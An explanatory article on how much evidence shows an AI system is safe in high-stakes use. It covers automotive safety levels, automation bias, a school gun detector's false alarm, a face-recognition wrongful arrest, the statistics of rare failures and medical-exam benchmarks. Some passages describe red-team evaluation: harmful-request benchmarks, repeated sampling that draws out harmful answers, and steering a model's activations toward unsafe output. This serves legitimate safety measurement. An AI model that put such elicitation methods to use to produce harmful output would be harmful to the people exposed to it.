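|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, traffic close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Icy mountain road | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |
| Slow city traffic | S1 | E4 | C3 | B |
| Car park at walking pace | S0 | E3 | C3 | None |

The icy road is as deadly as the motorway but gets a lower level because most cars are rarely driven on ice. Somebody who drives over a mountain pass to work all winter is on ice more often than that level assumes. The lower level makes no difference in this example, because engineers have to design the braking function to the strictest level that any situation requires, which is D.

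A function's safety level under ISO 26262 determines how rigorously engineers must design and test it. The level doesn't depend on how often the function is expected to malfunction, so a low average failure rate can't reduce it. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, applies when a camera works as designed but mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian.

### Context of use

Medical regulators have a similar idea for computer models. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers simulations used to evaluate medical devices. The developer first states the question the model will help answer, then defines the model's context of use, meaning its specific role and scope in answering that question. The risk depends on model influence, which is how much the model contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and decision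 consequence, which is how bad the result would be if the decision were wrong. The greater the risk, the more evidence the developer needs that the model can be trusted.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the same two factors, influence and consequence, in a seven-step framework for AI models that support regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. In one of its examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model decides, with no other evidence, which trial participants stay in hospital for monitoring after a dose and which are monitored as outpatients. Both factors are high. In another example, a model checks how full the vials of an injected drug are. A wrong volume could also hurt a patient, but the manufacturer tests a sample of vials separately, so the model has less influence and the risk is lower.

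The FDA issued this framework in January 2025 as draft guidance for public comment. It doesn't cover medical devices or the use of AI in drug discovery, and its recommendations wouldn't be binding even if finalized.

The weak point of such a framework is that a model's actual influence can differ from its documented influence. A hospital may describe a model as one input among several, but if busy staff nearly always follow its recommendations, the model is making the decisions.

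### When people stop catching errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it. It can cancel out a gain in accuracy. For example, an upgrade might raise a system's accuracy from 95% to 98% but lead the people checking it to trust it more and catch a smaller share of its errors.

| Per 10,000 cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
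| Accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Errors | 500 | 200 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 60% |
| Uncaught errors | 50 (0.5%) | 80 (0.8%) |

The upgrade removes three-fifths of the errors, yet the number that go uncaught rises by 60%. To prevent that rise, staff would have to catch 75% of the remaining errors. They might well fail to, since they now see one error in every 50 cases instead of one in 20, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. The upgrade also leaves staff with 330 fewer errors to correct, since they caught 450 before and catch 120 now. Whether that compensates for the 30 extra uncaught errors depends on how severe those errors are.

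Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment on how people respond to wrong AI predictions. In a simulation of remote monitoring, 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Everyone saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, its notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

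More accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by over 100%, which presumably means that participants became more worried about the stable patients than about the ones in danger. The notes meant to explain the data made very little difference, even though they sometimes didn't support the prediction. Participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar.

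This experiment is good evidence that people can follow a wrong prediction even with the right information in front of them. It is weaker evidence for the fall from 90% to 60% in the table, because it compared good and bad predictions, not people who had worked for months with systems of differing accuracy. Most participants were also students, who may defer more readily than experienced nurses.

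AI predictions can also work well in a hospital. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where a model that predicts deterioration was part of a wider intervention. The intervention was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who needed a rapid response team or intensive care, or whose heart or breathing stopped. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and it evaluated the model and the staff's response together, so it can't show how much the model contributed. The combined effect is more useful, though, to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the whole package.

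### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, a program that searches the schools' camera images for guns, flagged him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert.
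- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Safety staff reviewed it and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first police officer arrived.

Police pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him. They also detained three of his friends. Nobody had a weapon.

People had checked the image twice by then. Omnilert's monitoring team thought it looked like a gun and forwarded it, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The school system's safety staff then corrected the mistake within about two minutes. But the original alert had gone to 15 people, most of whom didn't need to act on it, and the principal could call the police without going through the safety staff. According to a later Baltimore Banner report, the state's inspector general for education found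 that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, and that a user who did this on a phone could overlook the text cancelling the alert.

The inspector general also found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. Guns in schools are so rare that this can happen even with extremely accurate software. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer claims the county has 12 false positives a day. If the software examined one image a second from each of about 7,000 cameras, it would process about 600 million images a day, and 12 false alarms would be one for every 50 million images. The software would be almost perfectly accurate per image even though nearly every alert would be false.

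IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the students' lawsuit, this alert had a confidence rating of 90%. A principal could easily read that as a 90% chance of a gun, but the record of past alerts suggests the chance was far lower.

Omnilert argues that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, so the system should send anything that might be one to trained people. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* notes that the same system did not detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. The argument for a low alert threshold is sound if a false alarm takes two minutes of a safety officer's time, but much weaker if it can bring armed police to a group of teenagers. The harm from a false alarm therefore depended on who received the alerts and whom they could call, and that harm helps to set the right threshold.

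Elsewhere in Baltimore, a far less accurate system seems to do less harm per mistake. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* describes scanners made by another company, Evolv, at the entrances of 27 city high schools. About 30% of 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert, or some 4,200 a day, nearly all for things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year. A false alarm there presumably means a bag search and a longer queue, which is a real harm when repeated thousands of times a day, but a different kind of harm from having a gun pointed at you.

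The danger of a false alarm also varies between people. The inspector general found no racial bias in how Omnilert flagged Allen, who is Black, but that doesn't settle whether the people who responded were biased. Allen's grandfather has asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. According to the lawsuit, an officer thanked the four for not running away, because that would have been "a real problem". The allegations haven't been tested in court.

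### Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody after a face-recognition search linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that police in West Fargo ran a photograph from the suspect's fake ID through the software, which returned Lipps's social-media picture as a possible lead. Detectives in neighbouring Fargo wrongly assumed that someone had also run the bank's surveillance photographs of the suspect. They obtained a warrant, and officers arrested her on 14 July 2025.

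The software may not have made a mistake. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, the Fargo police chief at the time pointed out that the person using a fake ID need not be the person in its photograph. The detectives treated a match to the photograph as evidence of who the thief was.

Even a search for the right photograph would have given weak evidence by itself. Suppose a database contains 100 million people and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. A search will return about 100 innocent people and at most one guilty one, so a match alone means about a 1% chance of guilt. If the culprit isn't in the database, every match is wrong. The same software would be much safer for checking whether a traveller matches their own passport photograph, because it would compare only one face with one picture.

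Detectives can make up for a low base rate by looking for other evidence. Lipps claims in her lawsuit that a West Fargo investigator had the same lead and declined to seek a warrant. If so, the same output did no harm in West Fargo but led to an arrest when another investigator used it. The charges were eventually dismissed because of her bank records, which supported her account that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. Police could have looked for such records before arresting her.

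She left jail around Christmas Eve. Part of her time in custody in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations, so the face match may not account for all of it. She says she lost her home, her car and her belongings while she was away, and dropping charges can't restore the months she spent in jail.

### Models with no fixed use

Omnilert's developer knew that schools would use its software to look for guns, but the developer of a general-purpose language model tests it before anyone knows most of its uses. One person may ask for the maximum dose of a drug to check a crossword answer, and another may ask in order to treat a child, so the developer can't assign the same decision consequence to both questions.

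One reply is to test the model again for each serious use. The hospital or bank that adopts it knows who will rely on the answers and what checks exist, so it can define a context of use, which the developer could not. The Ohio State researchers recommend testing people and software together, on cases where the software does well, moderately and badly. This is probably the best reply for organisations that can afford it. It doesn't help people who ask a chatbot for advice at home, who may misuse even correct advice. A developer can also change the model after the tests.

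Developers can also study how people use a model after release. Usage data can show that many people ask about drug doses, so the developer knows where to test next. It rarely shows what people did with the answers or whether anyone was hurt. Somebody also has to act on the data. In Baltimore County, thousands of alerts had hardly ever needed the police. That record was a reason to restrict who could call the police, well before the software flagged Allen.

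The remaining option is to restrict what people may use the model for. A written restriction is easy to issue, but it only works if users obey it. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that, according to Lipps's complaint, face-recognition vendors warn customers to corroborate matches, and the policies of West Fargo and North Dakota forbid officers to rely on a match alone, yet Lipps was still jailed. A restriction built into the process, such as a warrant form that a judge won't accept without independent evidence, would be harder to ignore. Such a restriction is easier to build for a police search than for a chatbot, because usually the only evidence of how a chatbot's answer will be used is what the user says.

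## How much testing would show that a rare, severe failure is rare enough?

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 prompts and sees no severe failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a chatbot that fails severely once in 10,000 answers would pass this test about nine times out of ten. A test with no severe failures can only put an upper limit on the rate.

### The rule of three

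If each answer has probability *p* of being a severe failure, and the answers are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

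*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system is tested on n prompts without a severe failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 prompts the limit is 0.3%, so at a million uses a day, the result is compatible with as many as 3,000 severe failures a day, though the true number may be far lower. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million prompts without a failure.

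Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure, and a model with half that rate has a 77% chance. A clean result therefore does little to distinguish the two models. Kaur also argues that benchmarks still have value, since 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

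The rule of three assumes that the prompts are independent and come from the same mix as real use. A thousand rewordings of ten questions may provide much less evidence than a thousand separate trials. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) adds that a language model's outputs are not always independent either.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They treated each mile as a trial. If *R* is the probability of driving a mile without a death, the number of death-free miles needed for confidence *C* is:

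*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

In 2013, the US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so *R* is 1 − 0.0000000109. With *C* at 95%, *n* is 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

That distance assumes that nobody dies during the test. If one person did, it would rise to about 435 million miles. Even a test with no deaths would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars were 20% safer, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet.

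*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's billion-mile figures use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the approximation, and the objection seems minor for the 11-billion-mile figure, because a fleet that drove that far would have nearly a hundred deaths.

### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers had already reached similar conclusions. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

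Engineers can estimate how many bug fixes a program needs by extrapolating from earlier fixes, but finding the remaining bugs can take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first bug fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

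*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that the program will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). The chance of another *t*₀ hours is therefore one half, so an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Some aircraft equipment has requirements about this strict.

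Evidence from outside the test, such as a good record with the same development methods, can help. But even if all ten earlier products met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini, again starting from no opinion, would put the probability that the next one does at only 11/12. They conclude that such evidence and testing together still fall well short of what the most critical systems need.

The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) found this message still valid, though faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With enough simulation, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are correct. The paper also denied that the earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit for all systems, which some readers had assumed it did.

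Testing takes less time when engineers can run inputs faster than the system would receive them in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test ten inputs a second. Chatbot developers can similarly run many prompts at once, but they still have to pay for the answers and for marking them accurately.

### Why the average is easier to measure than the tail

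How precisely a test can estimate a failure rate depends mainly on how many failures occur in it. Kalra and Paddock show that estimating a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 failures. A system may well make 96 errors of all kinds on a benchmark, but rarely 96 severe ones.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 prompts. A mild error has a weight of 1 and a severe error a weight of 100.

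| | Chatbot J | Chatbot K |
|---|---|---|
| Mild errors | 100 | 100 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 0 |
| Error rate | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 95% upper limit on error rate | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Measured harm | 300 | 100 |
| 95% upper limit on harm | about 730 | about 400 |

The upper limits on the error rates are only about a sixth higher than the measured rates. For harm, J's limit is more than twice the measured value, because two severe errors are compatible with an average of up to 6.3 per 1,000 prompts. Weighting multiplies that uncertainty by 100. (The harm limits ignore the much smaller uncertainty about mild errors.)

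K's result is easier to misread. The usual formula for a margin of error would put its harm at about 100 ± 19, but that range is narrow only because all the errors in the test were mild. By the rule of three, K could still make three severe errors per 1,000 prompts, which would add 300 to its harm.

To estimate J's severe-error rate to within 20%, the developer would need about 48,000 prompts if the true rate is 0.2%, and ten times as many if it is 0.02%.

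### Oversampling dangerous situations

A developer can set a tighter limit on the rate of severe failures with the same number of prompts by testing where those failures are likely. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's questions are about medical emergencies, and severe failures happen only there. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about ten such questions. If the developer instead tests 1,000 emergency questions and sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for those questions is 0.3%. Multiplying by their 1% share of use gives an overall limit of 0.003%. At a million uses a day, that is 30 failures, compared with 3,000 if a random sample of the same size had shown none.

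This calculation assumes that we know the share of emergency questions and that severe failures happen only in response to those questions. If the chatbot also failed severely on one in 10,000 of the other questions, it would cause 99 more failures a day, and the test would not detect any of them.

Researchers can oversample a model's answers as well as its questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

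To estimate such probabilities more efficiently, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and reweighted them. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. This method, importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

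Importance sampling requires the unsafe version to be capable of every answer the original could give. The researchers can ensure this by mixing in some of the original model. But if the unsafe version very rarely gives some kind of harmful answer, a limited sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Marking also has to be extremely accurate. If a marker wrongly calls one safe answer in 1,000 harmful, its errors will outweigh a true rate of one in 10,000. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such methods give estimates with no guarantee of accuracy.

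*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a related method for mathematics questions, which learns which versions of a question a model tends to get wrong and samples more of those. This reduces the testing needed most when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of question, and would help little if they were scattered at random.

### Milder events as leading indicators

Another option is to count milder events that happen more often. US drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013, or about 174 crashes for every death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 1.6 million crash-free miles would show a crash rate no higher than that, and 3.9 million injury-free miles would show the same for injuries.

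We can only draw conclusions about deaths from crash rates if we assume that crashes are about as likely to be fatal in automated cars as in human-driven ones, which might not be true. If automated cars had half as many crashes but each was three times as likely to be fatal, deaths would rise by 50%. Similarly, in the ChatGPT Health triage test, unnecessary urgency fell sharply with no sign of a fall in missed emergencies.

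Kaur borrows a rule from medical trials that a substitute measure supports a claim about the serious outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Confirming this for automated cars would take data on deaths, which the developer lacks. Milder events are still useful as warnings, since a sudden rise in injuries is a good reason to stop a trial even if no one has died.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

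Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that have not yet happened. For each test prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be tiny without being zero. They then use the ten riskiest prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

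Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-100-million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes that it will keep halving with each tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a 1% (10⁻²) chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about 10% (10⁻¹).

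The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many but not all distributions.

The main experiments used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. This probability can be calculated without sampling. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve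 to all the prompts.

A developer can use these results as a warning that a failure is probably coming, but they are too imprecise to certify that a failure is rare. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, while real systems handle billions of queries. They also assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts, though they acknowledged that attackers may adapt to the model.

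*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extrapolates differently. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model through extra training. ALE pushes the fine-tuned model's outputs in the direction opposite to that adjustment until the failure is common enough to measure, then uses those measurements to estimate the rate in normal use. The estimate depends on the relationship between the size of the push and the failure rate holding at rates too low to check directly.

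### How updates reset the evidence

These estimates apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could be. To be confident in the fix, engineers have to run the new version for a long time without a failure, even if the previous version had an excellent record.

RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would drive about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developer updated the software monthly and counted only the current version's miles, a month without a death would give an upper limit of about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. Each update would restart the count, so the fleet would never reach 275 million miles on one version.

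Discarding all the earlier miles seems too strict when an update only changes the dashboard screen. How much of the old evidence to keep depends on whether engineers can show that the update does not affect how the car drives. Showing this is harder with software than with a mechanical part, because a small change to a program can greatly change what it does. It is harder still with a language model, because further training can alter answers on subjects the developer never meant to change.

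Language-model developers can at least rerun the same prompts on every version, but this may not detect a change in the rate of a rare failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures before or after fine-tuning. The rule of three then gives both versions the same upper limit on the failure rate, 0.15%, even if one fails ten times as often as the other.

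## Do medical licensing exam scores show that an AI system is ready for patients?

A high score on a medical licensing exam is good evidence that an AI system knows a lot of medicine. It is much weaker evidence that patients can safely rely on the system, because the exam doesn't test how well the system communicates with patients or how dangerous its mistakes are.

### From a pass to nearly perfect scores

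MedQA, a popular test, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. In 2023, research papers reported that Google's Med-PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored above the pass mark for human candidates, which is roughly 60%. Scores have since risen close to the maximum. In a 2026 study, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97.4% of 500 such questions correctly, according to Dennstädt's article *Medicine* for the German technology site heise.

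Developers don't necessarily claim such scores make a model ready for patients. The Med-PaLM paper described its model as still inferior to clinicians. OpenAI said its consumer tool ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). However, Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the tool should "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". For someone with chest pain at midnight, that recommendation may matter more than a diagnosis. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that about 40 million people were using the tool daily within weeks of its release. OpenAI's disclaimer probably has little effect on what those people ask.

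### How an exam counts mistakes

Gemini scored 97.4%, which means it got 13 of the 500 questions wrong. The score would be the same whether those 13 questions were about the name of an enzyme or the signs of a heart attack, because accuracy counts every error equally.

This kind of scoring is compensatory, meaning that good answers on one topic make up for bad answers on another. Suppose an exam has 200 questions, 20 of them about recognising emergencies, and the pass mark is 60%. A candidate who gets only the 20 emergency questions wrong scores 90% and passes. A candidate who gets all 20 right but only 99 of the other 180 scores 59.5% and fails.

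This is tolerable for human candidates because the exam is only one of several requirements. A doctor in the US also has to finish medical school and work under the supervision of senior colleagues, who have a good chance of noticing someone who can't recognise an emergency. A company can release a chatbot to millions of users after benchmark testing, without any equivalent of that training and supervision.

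The exam also leaves some skills untested, because examiners can assume that someone who answers a hard question about asthma drugs can normally also listen to a patient and ask what is missing from the story. An AI system might answer the question just as well without having those other skills. *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark*, a 2025 editorial in NEJM AI by Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer, criticises the use of these exams as benchmarks on the grounds of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. A valid test of medical knowledge can fail to measure readiness for patients.

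Exam scores may overstate even a model's medical knowledge. Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a 2026 news article for the Journal of Medical Internet Research, reports that peer reviewers of the study that tested Gemini raised contamination as a problem. The benchmark questions and their answers were in the general models' training data, so the scores may partly reflect memorized answers.

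### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, directly tested whether people who use a model benefit from its medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

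The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
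| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the whole scenario. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

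Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the participant's first message left out important details in 16. Participants added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking out the correct ones. In one case, two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

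Some of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may come from the scoring. Participants got credit for naming any one relevant condition but named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one. The choice of action doesn't have this scoring problem and is closer to what determines harm. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, while participants in all groups did so in about 43%, with no significant difference between those who used a model and those who didn't. So the models' advice about urgency was poor even when no member of the public was involved, although they named a relevant condition almost every time.

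Bean and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the scenario right.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap. Each scenario had only about two dozen exam questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, and that much noise can hide a real relationship. With only three models, the study also can't show whether a model that does better on the whole exam tends to help its users more.

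The researchers tested whether a second language model playing the patient could replace human participants. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human rate. Their results predicted human performance only weakly for the choice of action and not at all for naming conditions.

The main limitation is that the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well behind the best available. A newer model might ask better questions and give clearer advice, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether gains on benchmarks will carry over to real users. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with a real headache may describe it more fully, or may be too frightened to do so.

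### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy and colleagues, at Mount Sinai in New York, tested a more recent product in January 2026, without human users. They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had commented on the symptoms, and obstacles such as a lack of insurance. Three physicians judged that half of the cases had a single correct level of urgency.

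| Correct advice | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health advised too little urgency in 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%). It advised too much in 83 of the 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home (64.8%). Most of these patients were told to book an appointment, and none were told to go to an emergency department. Accounts of the 64.8% figure differ, partly because the paper's abstract mentions 35% when describing the tool's failures, though 35% is the share it got right.

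Overall accuracy in these cases was about 66%. If OpenAI fixed every error about patients who could stay at home, accuracy would rise to 84%. Fixing every missed emergency instead would almost certainly prevent more harm, but would raise accuracy only to 73%.

The 52% is also an average of very different rates for two illnesses. All 64 emergency responses concerned either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The tool under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses but ketoacidosis in only five of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding those responses to the other 64 would cut the rate of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither figure measures how often the tool misses emergencies among its real users, because the cases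 weren't chosen to match what those users ask.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found another failure that a triage score would not show. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a suicide helpline. A 27-year-old man who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills got the banner in all 16 versions of his case. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger, he got it in none. The banner appeared in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

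An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how the tool performs in real use. According to DHInsights, the company welcomed the research but said that it designed the tool for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. The researchers had told the tool to choose one of four letters and not to ask any questions. They argue that this was a generous test, since real users would give less complete information than a doctor writing a case. The Oxford results support them on that point, though those came from older models.

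### Did the answer format cause the failures?

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the plain version of all 60 cases to six leading models, varying the wording of the question and the form of the answer. These are the under-triage rates for the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
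|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The answer format clearly matters, but not in the direction that OpenAI's objection would suggest. An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation restores the models' performance. Its evidence included an asthma case in which three models chose the emergency option at most 24% of the time when they had to answer with a letter, but always recommended emergency care in free text. With the original study's cases, however, free text produced more apparent failures than letters did, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim.

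Many of the free-text failures look less serious on inspection. A typical answer about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Graders had to assign each answer a single letter, and for this one they often chose the letter for "within 24–48 hours". But a patient who follows the original answer is in much less danger than one who waits two days. Sixty per cent of all free-text answers also depended on something the patient had yet to check or report.

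The replication is a good reason not to treat 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but it doesn't show that the tool is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models and used only one of the 16 versions of each case. On that version, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of four emergencies, so the 17% should be compared with 25%, a figure based on only four responses. The models also did badly in every format on the asthma case without test results. A clinician who reviewed the answers doubted that this case was an emergency, whereas the three physicians in the original study had agreed that it was. If doctors disagree about the right answer, changing the format can't show whether the models were wrong.

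Some newer models seem to do better, though on different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, the study of breathing problems, also reports results for the 50 high-risk responses from each model. ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 8% of them, compared with 4.7% of all its responses. Grok 4.1 did so in 22% of its high-risk responses and 13.3% of all its responses. All three models advised too little urgency more often for high-risk patients than for patients in general.

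### General models against clinical tools

If exam scores don't show which system is safer, a hospital might look for a direct comparison on realistic questions. Several exist, with conflicting results. In one, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which doctors use to look up medical evidence. Dennstädt reports the results, as does TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

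| | Exam questions | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' own queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
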